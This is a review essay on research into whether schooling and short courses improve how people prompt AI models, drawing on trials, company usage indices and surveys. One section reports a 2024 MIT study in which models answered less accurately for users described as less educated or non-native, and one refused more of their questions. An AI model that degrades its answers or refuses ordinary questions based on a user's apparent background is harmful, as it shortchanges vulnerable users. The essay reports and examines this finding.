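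The 40% figure may be too high. Each original pair of definitions produced 90 paraphrases, and the statistical model was usually trained on some of them and tested on others, so it could have learned to recognise bad originals instead of bad styles. The five AI models are also far weaker than the leading ones of 2026, and sorting requirements is a narrow task.

Still, the vocabulary result helps explain why students in Zurich who used more varied words got better applications. If varying the words has no effect when the content stays roughly the same, these students probably did better because they mentioned more of what the application should do.

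The harmful features, which are noun strings, long words and sentences packed with qualifications, are common in many academic subjects, and students learn them from their lecturers. Whether a degree helps or hurts people's prompting might therefore depend on whether it teaches them to write plainly or like a journal article.

### Using the right word or including the right fact

Students who struggle to get code from a language model often think the problem is that they don't know the proper programming terms, and teachers have tended to agree. *Substance Beats Style* tested this with 1,749 prompts by 80 American students who had taken one programming course. The students saw examples of what a small program should produce, described the program in words, and could try again if the resulting code failed.

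To test vocabulary, the researchers changed only specific terms in the prompts, such as replacing "integer" with "whole number" or the reverse. Across 65 such substitutions, using the standard term never reliably fixed the weak prompts. The models interpreted "whole number" correctly. But some wrong terms lowered the success rate, such as calling a list a "set", which is a different thing in programming, or asking a program to "print" a result that it should pass to other code.

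To test the effect of the information in a prompt, teachers listed the facts each program depended on, usually three to six. The code worked 86% of the time when a student's final prompt contained all of them, compared with 40% when at least one was missing. Some of the successes with incomplete prompts were flukes, such as those where the prompt listed the expected answers. One student described how to add up a shopping bill with tax but didn't mention rounding to two decimal places, and the code failed until the student added a sentence about rounding.

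Many students never found the missing sentence. They reworded what they had already written, got the same failure and reworded it again. Of the students who got into such a loop, 30% eventually succeeded, compared with 72% of the others. Three quarters of the edits in these loops added no new fact.

The comparison of 86% and 40% is observational, so abler students may have both included more facts and chosen easier ways to describe the problem. The researchers also identified the essential facts partly by looking at prompts that succeeded. The word substitutions don't have these weaknesses, and they are the part of the study that bears on general education. Vocabulary was the most straightforward benefit of broad schooling in the case for carry-over, so it matters that fixing it helped so little.

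Vocabulary should still help when it adds information that the rest of the prompt lacks, as "woodcut" and "median" do. When everyday words would convey the same thing, knowing the expert's term seems to make no difference. The art history student benefits from having seen woodcuts, and could probably do nearly as well by asking for "a print with thick black lines, as if carved in wood".

### Tricks, and the companies' own advice

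A 2023 Twitter poll by Mollick suggested that calling a model a genius writer did not help. He and colleagues at Wharton have since tested such tricks properly in their *Prompting Science Reports* (2025), mostly by asking models difficult multiple-choice questions many times with different wording. Saying "please" instead of giving an order made no difference on average, although it made results much better on some questions and much worse on others. Offering the model money or threatening it had no overall effect either.

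Telling a model to answer as an expert in the subject generally did not make it more accurate, and telling it to answer as someone ignorant, such as a small child, often made it less accurate. Asking for step-by-step reasoning modestly improved older models' answers on average, but it helped little with models that already work through a problem before answering.

These results are fairly encouraging for generalists, since a philosophy graduate doesn't seem to be missing any secret techniques. But a multiple-choice question already contains everything needed to answer it. So the reports can show that a trick doesn't work, but not how much context helps in a request like the treasurer's.

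The AI companies' guides from 2025 focus more on context than on special phrases. OpenAI's guide to GPT-4.1 warned that the model followed instructions more literally than earlier ones and inferred less about what users meant. Anthropic's guide to its Claude 4 models advised users to give the reason for an instruction. It suggested that a user who forbids ellipses also explain that software will read the text aloud and can't pronounce them. The model can then avoid other things that would sound wrong. Anthropic also recommended showing a prompt to a colleague who knows little about the task, to see whether they could follow it.

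A writing teacher would recognise all of this advice, because it is about writing for a reader. It gives the second link some support, since the companies that know these models best recommend habits that good schooling tries to teach. But recommending a habit doesn't show how much it helps, and a page of this advice takes a few minutes to read, so people might learn it without a broad education.

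### Software that searches for better prompts

Companies that use the same prompt thousands of times can also let software find the best wording. Motger and colleagues describe the basic method, in which the software tries a prompt on examples with known right answers, counts the correct results, changes the prompt and tries again, keeping whichever version scores best. In newer versions of the method, such as the 2025 program GEPA, a language model reads the failed attempts and proposes changes, which can considerably reduce the number of trials needed.

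For a firm that sorts ten thousand customer complaints a week, this could replace most of the skill of phrasing. Someone still has to label a few hundred complaints correctly first, because those labels define the goal. If the labeling is careless, the resulting prompt will reproduce its errors. The work moves from the third link to the fourth, checking whether a high score reflects what people wanted.

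The treasurer has one budget, no examples of right answers, and no score that a program could try to raise. She will send her prompt once or twice. Most everyday requests are like this, so software that optimises prompts replaces much less of ordinary people's prompting skill than its success in industry might suggest.

### When the answer depends on who seems to be asking

All of this assumes that people who send the same request get equally good answers. Elinor Poole-Dayan, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara of MIT tested that assumption in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024). They added a short biography of an imaginary user before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, and varied the user's education, command of English and country.

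The three models tested were less accurate when the user's biography described someone with little education or weak English, and the drop was largest when it described both. One of them, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, refused to answer about 11% of questions from less educated users who were not native speakers, compared with under 4% when there was no biography.

The right answer to a multiple-choice question is the same for everyone, so these results can't be justified by any good reason a system may have to explain things more simply to someone who left school early. The questions were also identical, so the user's prompting skill played no part.

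Education can therefore affect results without helping people say what they want. If a model gives less careful answers when someone's spelling or phrasing suggests little schooling, graduates will get better output even if their requests contain the same information. In a study that compares graduates with other people, this would look like better prompting. It might account for part of the effect of fluency in Zhou and colleagues' data, though they did not test for it.

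The practical effect is unclear because few people begin a request with their biography, and the three models date from 2024, so later ones may behave quite differently. Researchers could measure it by collecting requests from people with more and less schooling, having an editor correct the spelling and grammar without adding facts, and comparing the answers to both versions. If editing removed most of the gap in answer quality between the two groups, the educated group's advantage would come from how their prompts sounded; otherwise, it would come from what they had thought to include.

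## Trials of short courses in prompting

If people can learn to write good prompts in an afternoon, general education is a slow way to teach the skill. Researchers have tested training that ranges from a two-sentence reminder to six weeks of tutoring. Most of the trials are small, and in some, researchers did not check whether the training led to better output.

### Learning to state requirements

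In *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?*, Ma, Shen and colleagues (2024) taught people to state requirements, which are things the result must satisfy, such as the treasurer's limit of 300 words. They left out most of what prompting courses usually cover because they reasoned that software can polish wording and add standard tricks, but each person has to say what they want.

The researchers report results for 30 people with little experience of complex prompts, from fields as different as literature and mechanical engineering. They randomly assigned half to 40 minutes of training in requirements. The other half had a conventional lesson of the same length, with a YouTube tutorial on prompting followed by practice with ChatGPT.

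One of the training exercises used a modified version of the game Tetris:

1. The learner tries out a working copy of the game.
2. The learner lists the main parts of the program, such as creating the board and handling the pieces, and then fills in the details of each part.
3. A chatbot compares these statements with a list of requirements written by an expert. If the learner gets the board's rows and columns the wrong way round, the chatbot suggests checking its dimensions. If the learner forgets the title, the chatbot asks what is on top of the board.
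4. When the learner gets a requirement right, the expert's wording of it appears in a document beside the chat.
5. If a requirement is wrong or vague, the software can build a game that follows it in an unwelcome way. Given "Use keys to move pieces", it might produce a Tetris in which the pieces can move upward, because the learner never ruled that out.

The last step lets learners see what they failed to specify. A treasurer who asked only for "staff costs by role" might likewise realize what the request had left out after reading a summary that showed the nurse's pay.

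Before and after the lesson, everyone wrote prompts to recreate other programs, such as a customised Connect 4 or a travel adviser. Each prompt got one mark for the share of the expert's requirements it stated correctly and another for the share of the desired features that appeared when GPT-4o followed it. The average of the two marks rose from 21.9% to 40.9% in the group trained in requirements. In the other group, it rose by less than one percentage point from 24.8%.

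In the trained group, the mark for requirements rose by 25 points and the mark for output by 13, so much of the improvement in prompts carried over to the output. Each group had only 15 people, but the difference between the groups was about one standard deviation, which is large enough for a trial of this size to detect. Some of that difference may have come from effort, since the trained group spent 19 minutes on the final test and the others 14.

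After training, people left out fewer requirements (3.2 on average, down from 5.6) but misstated slightly more (0.7, up from 0.5). Across all the prompts, those with more omissions tended to produce worse output, while the number of misstated requirements made no apparent difference. But so few were misstated that the researchers could easily have missed an effect.

Ma and colleagues also put everyone's prompts through an automatic rewriter. This increased the conventional group's gain to 7.3 points, still well below the 19 points that the other group gained without it. The rewriter could add an ordinary requirement that people had forgotten, such as a message when a game ends in a tie. It never added an unusual one, crossing out the winning cells, to any of 51 prompts that lacked it.

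When the researchers ran the same prompts on a newer model, OpenAI's o3-mini, the trained group's gain grew to 23 points and the other group's to 2. The newer model followed stated requirements more faithfully, so stating them helped more. Both models are far behind the leading ones of late 2026, which may be better at guessing common requirements.

The final test came straight after the lesson, so it doesn't show whether the skill lasted. The test programs were new to the learners but similar to the ones they had practised on. As in the Zurich study, people could also see the goal, and they still did poorly. The trained group averaged 41%, so its prompts and their output missed more than half of what was wanted, and the best person scored only 63%.

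### From a two-sentence reminder to half an hour of practice

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging GenAI policy and practice*, tested whether trained skill lasts. They randomly assigned all 1,024 students in an introductory programming course at the University of Toronto Mississauga to one of four kinds of instruction. The results cover only the 431 students who completed every stage, fewer than half of those assigned, but dropout was similar in all four groups.

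The instruction concerned prompts for learning, which ask an AI system for help in understanding a problem instead of the answer. According to the researchers, such a prompt has six parts:

- the role the AI should play;
- the learner's level;
- the problem;
- what the learner finds difficult;
- what the AI should not give away;
- how it should teach.

In each test, students wrote prompts on behalf of an imaginary classmate stuck on some code, and research assistants marked the prompts for these six parts.

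The first group only read a two-sentence instruction to use AI as a tutor, not a shortcut. The second group read three comics in which a student wrote a good prompt. The third worked through the same stories and chose each part of the prompt from three options. The fourth chose each part and then wrote it in their own words, with automated feedback.

| Instruction | Typical time | Gain straight away | Gain six weeks later | Final exam mark |
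|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 1 minute | 8 points | 6 points | 67.2% |
| Comics | 3 minutes | 39 points | 15 points | 70.8% |
| Choosing | 11 minutes | 45 points | 17 points | 69.1% |
| Choosing and writing | 37 minutes | 51 points | 24 points | 71.0% |

All four groups had started with an average of 23% or 24%, so three minutes of comics produced most of the immediate gain that students got from 37 minutes of practice. Six weeks later, the three longer lessons had lost more than half their effect, but students who had practised writing had still improved on their starting score by 18 points more than students who had read the reminder.

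The reminder may have had no effect. Students took the first test in week 1 and got their instruction in week 8, and every group got some instruction. A gain of 8 points could come from taking the test again or from seven weeks of a programming course.

The last test took place during the final exam, on paper and without AI. It was one question about databases, which the course had not covered, so students could apply what they had learned to an unfamiliar topic. The task was otherwise the same, which makes this fairly near transfer.

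The marks measure how many of the six parts taught in the longer lessons a prompt contained. Nobody sent the prompts to an AI system to see whether they produced better explanations. At least one part, the AI's role, may matter little, since the Wharton experiments found that telling a model to answer as an expert generally didn't make it more accurate. Gains on that part were also among the quickest to fade. Students who read the comics improved by 48 points on it at first, but by only 5 points six weeks later.

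Exam marks did not differ significantly between the groups. The data are compatible with a difference of up to about 7.6 percentage points between any two groups, so better prompting might have helped a little. A large effect from one short lesson on a whole course would be surprising. Xiao and colleagues also point out that students with the most skill didn't report using it more. Every group reported asking AI for help with learning more than once a week on average since the lesson, and the reminder group reported slightly more use than the group that chose from options.

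### When better prompts did not improve the work

In *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?*, Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues (2026) tested graduate robotics students in Switzerland on practical tasks as well as learning. They randomly assigned the students to one of two AI tutors for three lab sessions over six weeks. One tutor gave no help until the student's prompt was clear and showed some thought, and it offered two improved versions of any prompt that fell short. The other accepted any prompt but replied with questions instead of solutions.

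The researchers sorted the 66 students in the third session into four groups by their prompts. Of the 47 who wanted working code, 33 wrote good prompts and 14 wrote poor ones. Another 11 mainly wanted help with errors, and 8 mainly asked for explanations. The four groups did about equally well on the programming tasks.

This is some evidence against the third link in the chain, from better prompts to better output. But comparing groups of only 33 and 14 would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were about 0.9 standard deviations. The tutors could also look up the course's exercises and solutions, so a student who described a task badly might have got suitable help anyway.

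Students took a test of understanding before and after the session, and the eight who asked for explanations improved most. They went from 0.47 standard deviations below average to 0.25 above. Some of that gain could be chance, because people who do unusually badly on one test tend to do better on the next.

After six weeks with one of the two tutors, 52 students used an ordinary version of the chatbot for a three-week project. Of the 23 who had used the tutor that corrected prompts, 8 now mainly sent poor prompts about errors, compared with 2 of the 29 who had used the questioning tutor. Four of the 23 mainly asked for explanations, compared with 13 of the 29. Surprisingly, correcting students' prompts seems to have improved their later prompts less than asking them questions about the subject did.

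One likely reason is that the first tutor wrote too much of the students' prompts for them. In the third session, students pasted in 17 of its 35 suggested prompts unchanged. The Tetris exercise, by contrast, showed learners the expert's wording only after they had found the requirement themselves. But students chose whether to use the chatbot for the project, and every group had a tutor, so Brender and colleagues can't show whether correcting prompts was worse than no training.

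The students rated the tutor that corrected prompts as more helpful, both for learning and for writing useful prompts. Their later behaviour suggests they were wrong about its help with writing prompts. This is a reason to distrust courses that measure success by asking people whether they improved.

### Training people at work

Bashardoust, Feng and colleagues, in *The Effect of Education in Prompt Engineering*, compared people's opinions of their progress with the quality of their work. Twenty-nine science journalists in Switzerland attended a two-hour workshop in April 2024. Before and after it, they used ChatGPT to turn the abstract of a medical article into a short social media post. One article was about psychiatric hospitals and the other about gun violence, and half the journalists started with each.

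After the workshop, the journalists' average rating of their own expertise rose from 3.38 to 3.72 out of 7. Their rating of ChatGPT's helpfulness fell from 4.93 to 4.76, which could easily be chance. The share who refined their prompts over several attempts rose from 55% to 72%.

Four experts then marked the posts without knowing which predated the training. A post lost a point for each error or misleading statement and gained one for each useful detail, such as a limitation of the research. Scores rose for the article on hospitals and fell for the one on gun violence. Bashardoust and colleagues suggest that the training suited one topic better than the other, but arranging the scores by group points to a simpler explanation.

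| | Hospitals article | Gun violence article |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists who started with hospitals | −1.31 (before training) | −0.62 (after training) |
| Journalists who started with gun violence | −0.69 (after training) | 0.13 (before training) |

The second group did better on both articles, by 0.62 and 0.75 points. We would expect this if the training had no effect and the second group happened to have more of the better science writers. If the training caused these differences, it must have improved scores on one article and lowered them almost equally on the other.

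Scores fell by about 0.07 points after the workshop, averaged over both articles. This makes a very large improvement unlikely, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest one. The researchers calculate that they would have needed 222 people to reliably detect an effect of 0.39 standard deviations. The 285 ordinary readers who rated the posts for qualities such as clarity and engagement also saw little difference. The journalists wrote their second post on the same day with the same model, so the trial doesn't show whether any skill would have lasted or worked elsewhere.

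In *Prompt Coach*, Mehra, Singi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 software developers at Accenture an hour with a coaching program. It scored their prompts on eight qualities and asked questions about any that were weak, such as what the code should do if a list is empty. The average score rose from 63 to 72 out of 100, and all 15 agreed that the coaching had improved their prompts.

The study is weak evidence that coaching improves results. It had no comparison group, the second set of tasks might have been easier to describe, and the same AI model coached the developers and marked their prompts, using the same criteria for both. The researchers did not test the code that the prompts produced or check whether the developers still wrote better prompts a month later.

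Before the coaching, the developers averaged 80 for clarity but only 51 for stating constraints and 53 for saying how to handle errors. Coaching raised the last two to 66 and 69 and left clarity unchanged. Like the beginners in *Substance Beats Style*, these developers had more to gain from adding information than from writing more clearly. If a general education mostly teaches people to write clear sentences, it wouldn't have taught these developers to state constraints or say how to handle errors.

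The largest workplace trial, reported in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026), involved 388 employees of the clothing company Gap. It is also the hardest to interpret. A morning group learned the features of Microsoft's Copilot assistant and how to write basic prompts. An afternoon group learned to treat Copilot as a "thought partner", like a smart intern, and practised revising their requests. Everyone then wrote a response to concerns about the company's use of AI, and another AI model marked the responses.

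The best documents from the afternoon group were better than the best from the morning group. But people may write differently after lunch, and the analysis covers only 210 documents, which the two groups handed in at different rates. Many people in the afternoon group had reason to be discouraged, because they had just attempted a joint exercise in which 77 people couldn't connect with their partners. If the discouraged people gave up more often than others, the group's remaining documents would look better. Farach and colleagues, who work for Microsoft, acknowledge these problems with timing and missing documents.

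### Whether schooling changes what people gain

None of these trials set out to compare graduates with people who left school early, so they don't show whether a short course would narrow the gap between them. In Toronto, gains did not differ reliably between computer science students and students on other programmes, or between students who rated their own programming ability highly and those who rated it lower. But the comparison between programmes is imprecise, because 82% of the students who gave their programme were in computer science. Ma and colleagues found no link between people's gains and traits such as age, but with 30 people they could have detected only a strong one.

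Among the Accenture developers, years of experience had a correlation of only 0.11 with the quality of their first prompts. The researchers conclude that prompting is a separate skill from programming, but with 15 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.6. Nearly all the journalists had a master's degree or a doctorate, so their results can't show whether general education helps either.

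The scores from before the training do bear on the education claim. The Toronto students had all got into university, yet when they wrote a prompt to help a classmate learn, they almost never mentioned the classmate's level, which is much the same as failing to say who the reader is. Like most people in the tumour experiment, they may have known the principle without noticing that it applied.

Forty minutes of training in requirements raised scores by about one standard deviation, which is more than even the larger estimate of what college adds to critical thinking. This doesn't show that the short course did more for people than college, because effects are nearly always larger on a test of exactly what a course has just taught than on a test of general ability.

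Short courses may also work only because the people who take them already read and write well. The Toronto students needed about three minutes to learn from the comics, but their university had admitted them partly for their ability to learn by reading. Giving the same comics to adults with little schooling would show how much the lesson depends on earlier education.

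## What records of everyday AI use show

In nearly all of these trials and experiments, researchers chose the task. AI companies have records of what people ask for when they choose the task themselves. These records cover far more people than any trial, but they rarely show who the users are, and only the user knows whether a reply was what they wanted.

In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) analysed a random sample of a million conversations from one week in November 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. To protect privacy, Claude read the conversations instead of the researchers. It answered a fixed set of questions about each one, including how many years of education someone would need to understand the user's prompt, how many to understand the reply, and whether the task succeeded. The researchers then averaged the answers by country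 and US state.

### Prompts and replies at the same level

In places where prompts took more schooling to understand, the replies did too. The correlation was 0.925 across 117 countries and 0.928 across 50 US states (counting Washington, D.C., and leaving out Wyoming). Appel and colleagues think this suggests that how people prompt the AI "determines how effective it can be". They add that Claude can give highly sophisticated replies but tends to do so only when the prompt is sophisticated. If they are right, this strongly supports the third link in the chain, from better prompts to better output.

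Claude estimated the years of schooling from the text alone, so the figures don't measure users' own education. A surgeon may ask how long to boil an egg, which a child could understand, while a school leaver may paste in a contract that many graduates would struggle with. As a check, the researchers matched conversations to occupations and found that prompts got higher estimates when they involved tasks from occupations where more workers have degrees. This shows that the measure can distinguish between tasks such as legal work and cooking, but it doesn't show that it can distinguish graduates from non-graduates who want help with the same task.

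The topic of a conversation could produce the whole match. Prompts about software took an average of 13.8 years of schooling to understand, and so did the replies. For everyday personal tasks, the averages were 9.1 years for prompts and 9.4 for replies. Suppose these were the only two topics, and that a share *p* of a country's conversations were about software. The country's averages would be:

- prompts: 9.1 + 4.7*p*
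- replies: 9.4 + 4.4*p*

A country with 60% software conversations would average 11.9 years for prompts and 12.0 for replies. One with 30% would average 10.5 and 10.7. Every country would fall on the same straight line, giving a correlation of 1, even if how people wrote had no effect on the replies. Real conversations cover many more topics, but the same thing would happen whenever hard topics have hard questions and hard answers.

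Country averages are also weak evidence about individuals. Two people in Denmark might ask for the same program, one in a clear paragraph and one in a muddled line, and get equally good code. Averaging their conversations with thousands of others would hide this.

In the June 2026 edition of the index, the years of schooling needed to understand a prompt and its reply had a correlation of 0.87 across conversations (Anthropic, 2026), so averaging over countries can't explain all of the match. But both levels depended heavily on what people were asking for. Prompts for academic papers took more than 16 years of schooling to understand on average, while prompts for recipes took fewer than 10.

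The June data also fit poorly with the idea that Claude gives sophisticated replies only to sophisticated prompts. Replies were about one year of schooling above the prompts on average. The gap was widest where people described something for Claude to build, at 2.6 years for images and graphics, 1.9 for games and 1.7 for apps and websites. There was almost no gap for blog posts and academic papers, where people often paste in a draft. Anthropic notes that some of the difference may be stylistic, because people type tersely and Claude replies in polished prose.

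Replies probably do mirror prompts to some extent, since well-organised prompts also tended to get well-organised replies when Zhou and colleagues varied only how fluently a request was written. The logs can't show how much of the match is due to mirroring.

A reply that takes more schooling to understand isn't necessarily better. The school treasurer wants a summary for parents who have never read a budget. If her full prompt works, the reply should take fewer years of schooling to understand than the generic summary from the bare prompt, so it would count as less sophisticated by this measure.

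### Whether harder prompts succeed more often

Appel and colleagues found that Claude succeeded less often in countries with more sophisticated prompts, the opposite of what we would expect if sophisticated prompting made Claude more effective. Across US states, Claude succeeded more often where prompts were more sophisticated, but the link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for income, the mix of uses, and other features of the conversations.

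They suggest that people in better-educated countries attempt harder tasks. This could lower those countries' success rates. Claude judged 61% of software conversations successful, compared with 78% of those about personal tasks. If 60% of one country's conversations were about software and the rest about personal tasks, its success rate would be about 68%. A second country with the shares reversed would have a rate of about 71%. The first country would have more sophisticated prompts but a lower success rate, even though its people were no worse at prompting.

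The controls are meant to remove such differences, but they might also remove some of the benefit of good prompting. One control is how long people needed to finish a task with Claude's help, and someone who writes a complete request may need less time. A modest benefit would also be easy to miss with only 50 states. The result therefore doesn't support the claim that prompting determines how effective the model can be, though it doesn't rule out that prompting makes some difference.

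Time savings fit the researchers' interpretation better. By Claude's estimates, people finished tasks about 9 times faster with AI when the prompt took 12 years of schooling to understand, and about 12 times faster when it took 16. But this compares different tasks, not different people doing the same task. Drafting an analysis plan without AI may take a person much longer than answering a question about a product, which leaves more time to save.

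All these results depend on Claude's judgement of its own work. If the treasurer thanks Claude for a neat summary and closes the window, the transcript will look like a success even if the parents can't follow the summary on Thursday. The researchers compared Claude's ratings with a person's on a small set of conversations, and they claim only that the measures are directionally accurate.

How researchers word their questions to Claude can also change the results. In a pilot described in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, Anthropic (2026) let three outside groups each analyse about 250,000 conversations without reading them. The groups first tried their questions on a public collection of chats, where they could check Claude's answers against the text. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations, which are less casual.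 Anthropic says such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations behind the categories.

### Do people get better with practice?

*Learning curves*, the March 2026 edition of the index, compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users (Anthropic, 2026). Claude judged the longer-term users' conversations successful about 5 percentage points more often. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported the relative increase, a 10% higher success rate, and described "AI fluency" as America's next class war.

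Experienced users might bring easier tasks. To test this, Anthropic compared people within narrow categories of task, such as valuing a particular company, and the difference fell to about 3 points. When it also controlled for model, country, language and type of use, the difference was about 4 points.

None of these controls accounts for the people who gave up. Suppose half of new users succeed in 75% of their conversations, the other half succeed in 55%, and nobody improves. New users would average 65%. If half of the less successful group left within six months, those who remained would average about 68%, which is 3 points higher without any learning. People who signed up early may also have been more technical from the start. Anthropic acknowledges both problems, and solving them would require following the same people from their first week.

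Another result in the same data suggests that the two groups were different kinds of people. The schooling needed to understand a user's prompts rose by almost a year for every year since they had signed up. A year of using a chatbot is unlikely to teach as much as a year of school, so most of this rise probably reflects who joined early and what they ask for. Longer-standing users were also 7 percentage points more likely to be using Claude for work.

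The smaller studies of Zurich students and of artists found no benefit from experience. The logs cover many more people, so they could reveal a difference of 3 or 4 points that those studies would miss. But in each of the smaller studies, everyone did the same tasks and outsiders measured the results.

If practice does help, it is an alternative to general education and possibly an addition to it. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, told Axios that people can develop skills for getting more value out of AI systems. Someone who left school at sixteen can practise as easily as a graduate if they have a reason to.

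### Knowledge of the task in programming sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Because people mostly contributed direction, these sessions are a good place to look for the effects of different kinds of knowledge.

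Claude rated how expert each user seemed at the task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. An accountant who had never used the programming language Python could count as an expert by stating exactly which accounting rules a Python script had to enforce. The strictest measure of success required firm evidence in the session, such as passing software tests. Novices met this standard in 15% of sessions, and people rated intermediate or higher met it in 28% to 33%. The comparison is between sessions with the same kind of work, subject, month and estimated value, and it separates people in software jobs from everyone else.

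A person's occupation mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software and mathematical occupations reached the same standard 34% of the time, and people in other occupations 29%. These results support Goedecke's view that knowledge of the relevant field is what counts. They are more encouraging for generalists than his example of Tao, because most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, which suggests that a working knowledge of the subject is nearly as useful as mastery.

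However, the measure of expertise is partly circular, much like the measure of theory of mind that Riedl and Weidmann appear to have used. Claude rated expertise partly by how precisely people framed their directions, which is itself a prompting skill. It also looked at whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session full of misunderstandings could lower the expertise rating as well as the chance of success. Because the ratings mix knowledge with prompting, the study can't show that knowledge leads people to write better prompts.

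### How often people state what they want

In *The AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic (2026) used a model to check 9,830 Claude.ai conversations from one week in January 2026 for 11 behaviours. The model recorded whether each behaviour appeared at least once in a conversation. The table gives the results for seven of these behaviours and compares conversations in which Claude produced an artifact, such as a document, an app or a piece of code, with all the others.

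| What the user did | All conversations | With an artifact | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised or built on earlier replies | 85.7% | 94.1% | 84.5% |
| Clarified the goal | 51.1% | 64.0% | 49.3% |
| Gave examples of a good result | 41.1% | 52.9% | 39.5% |
| Specified a format | 30.0% | 42.8% | 28.3% |
| Noticed that Claude might lack context | 20.3% | 15.8% | 21.0% |
| Questioned its reasoning | 15.8% | 13.0% | 16.2% |
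| Checked facts | 8.7% | 5.5% | 9.2% |

Anthropic's 85.7% figure for iteration covers only conversations with several exchanges, so it excludes those in which someone asked one question and left. It shows that people who continue a conversation usually build on what came before, but not that most people revise their requests.

People who iterated showed an average of 2.67 of the other behaviours, compared with 1.33 for people who didn't. Anthropic therefore advises users to stay in the conversation. That may be good advice, but a longer conversation gives people more chances to show these behaviours, and a difficult task could lead them both to persist and to explain more. The index doesn't measure whether the results were better.

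The finding most relevant to the education claim is that people said who the output was for in only 17.6% of conversations. Many requests have no reader except the person asking, so leaving this out is often not a mistake. It would be more informative to know how often people name the reader when they ask for a letter or a handout, and whether graduates do so more often than others.

When Claude was producing an artifact, people gave more direction but did less visible checking. Anthropic suggests that people may check less because polished work looks finished, or that they may check outside the chat by testing an app or showing a draft to a colleague. The logs would not record checks made outside the chat.

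Other evidence suggests that iteration may help. A group at Stanford University, one of the three in Anthropic's pilot, found that friction between people and Claude was common but often productive. When people saw a poor attempt, they noticed where their request was unclear and were pushed to say what they meant. In the January index, Claude judged 67% of Claude.ai conversations successful, but only 49% of requests sent by developers' software. The researchers could examine the software's requests only one exchange at a time. Appel and colleagues think the chance to clarify may explain part of the difference, although the tasks also differed.

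If this is right, a good first prompt matters less than it seems. A person who writes a vague request but recognises what is wrong with the reply may get the same result as someone who wrote a full brief, but take longer.

### Prompts from different social classes

The company logs don't record how users grew up or how well off they are. For *The AI Gap*, Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2025) surveyed 1,000 native English speakers in Britain and the United States and asked them to copy in the last ten requests they had sent to a chatbot, which produced 6,482 prompts. Participants placed themselves on a ten-step social ladder, and the researchers counted steps 1 to 3 as lower class, 4 to 7 as middle and 8 to 10 as upper.

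| | Lower | Middle | Upper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average prompt length in words | 27.0 | 22.3 | 18.4 |
| Concreteness of the words, from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete) | 2.66 | 2.63 | 2.57 |
| Prompts with social phrases such as "hi" | 6.3% | 5.1% | 4.3% |

Upper-class users wrote significantly shorter prompts than lower-class users, and their words were slightly but significantly more abstract than those of the other two groups. The differences in social phrases could be due to chance, although the study's abstract presents greetings and thanks as typical of lower-class users.

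Bassignana and colleagues speculate that upper-class people need fewer words because they have larger vocabularies. They found no significant difference between the classes in the variety of words in their prompts, but they attribute this to prompts being too limited a kind of text to show a difference.

The difference in length is at least as likely to reflect different tasks. Upper-class and middle-class participants used chatbots more for writing, coding and data analysis, and lower-class participants used them more for brainstorming, general conversation and factual questions. People also wanted different things when they asked about the same subject, such as money: one lower-class participant asked for the best way to reduce debt, and one upper-class participant asked how long to invest for. In the Argentine trial, where everyone had the same task, people with more schooling and people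 with less wrote messages of about the same total length.

The survey didn't examine the replies, so it can't show whose prompts were better. A shorter prompt could be efficient or incomplete. The full version of the treasurer's request is about 70 words long, well above the average for any class, but most requests don't need to be that long. A concrete prompt could even have an advantage, since "a handout for parents" gives a system more information than "a communication for stakeholders".

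Social class also differs from education. Participants judged their own position, and a well-paid builder might choose a higher step than a badly paid lecturer. The researchers recorded participants' level of education but compared the prompts by class. They released the data, so someone could repeat the comparison by education. The prompts may not be fully representative, since participants chose which ones to paste in and some may have had an AI system invent them.

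### Use of ChatGPT by education

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, matched messages to users' education records in a secure system that released only group totals. Among users without a bachelor's degree, 37% of messages were related to work, compared with 46% for people with a bachelor's degree and 48% for those with some graduate education. Adjusting for other characteristics cut these differences roughly in half.

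Those figures describe what people use ChatGPT for, not how well they prompt it. They also leave out a good deal of work use, because according to OpenAI the study covered only consumer plans, not the separate business accounts that some employers pay for. If such accounts are more common in graduate jobs, the true gap in work use is larger than the figures show.

Differences in use could still lead to differences in skill. A person who uses AI at work may get feedback that a casual user doesn't, such as a manager returning a report that missed the point. But differences in use also mean that a simple comparison of graduates' and non-graduates' conversations would mix up prompting with the choice of task, as the comparison of countries did. The method that Chatterji and colleagues used could avoid much of this problem. Researchers could take one common request, such as asking for a letter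 of complaint, and compare how often people with different levels of education say what outcome they want.

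## Why a written request leaves out part of the goal

When we count how often people say what they want, we assume that they could say it, but parts of a goal are hard for anyone to put into words, even a good writer. The reasons come from several fields, and schooling could help with some much more than others.

### What people know but can't say

Tacit knowledge is what people know and act on but cannot fully put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who popularized the idea, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was a familiar face, which we can pick out of a crowd of thousands without being able to say how. The school treasurer knows her readers in a similar way. She would notice if a sentence in the handout sounded like a telling-off, but she couldn't write a rule that excluded all such sentences.

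Some of this knowledge lacks only a name, and education can supply it, as when an art history student learns the word "woodcut". But education also adds to what people know tacitly. Polanyi described a medical student who at first sees only the ribs and heart in a chest X-ray, but begins to see signs of disease after some weeks among specialists. Much of what the student has gained is a way of seeing, which is hard to put into writing. So an expert may leave more of what they know out of a request than a beginner does, although the expert is also better at spotting a bad answer.

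People can also be wrong about their own reasons. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of people chose the one on the far right and 12% the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

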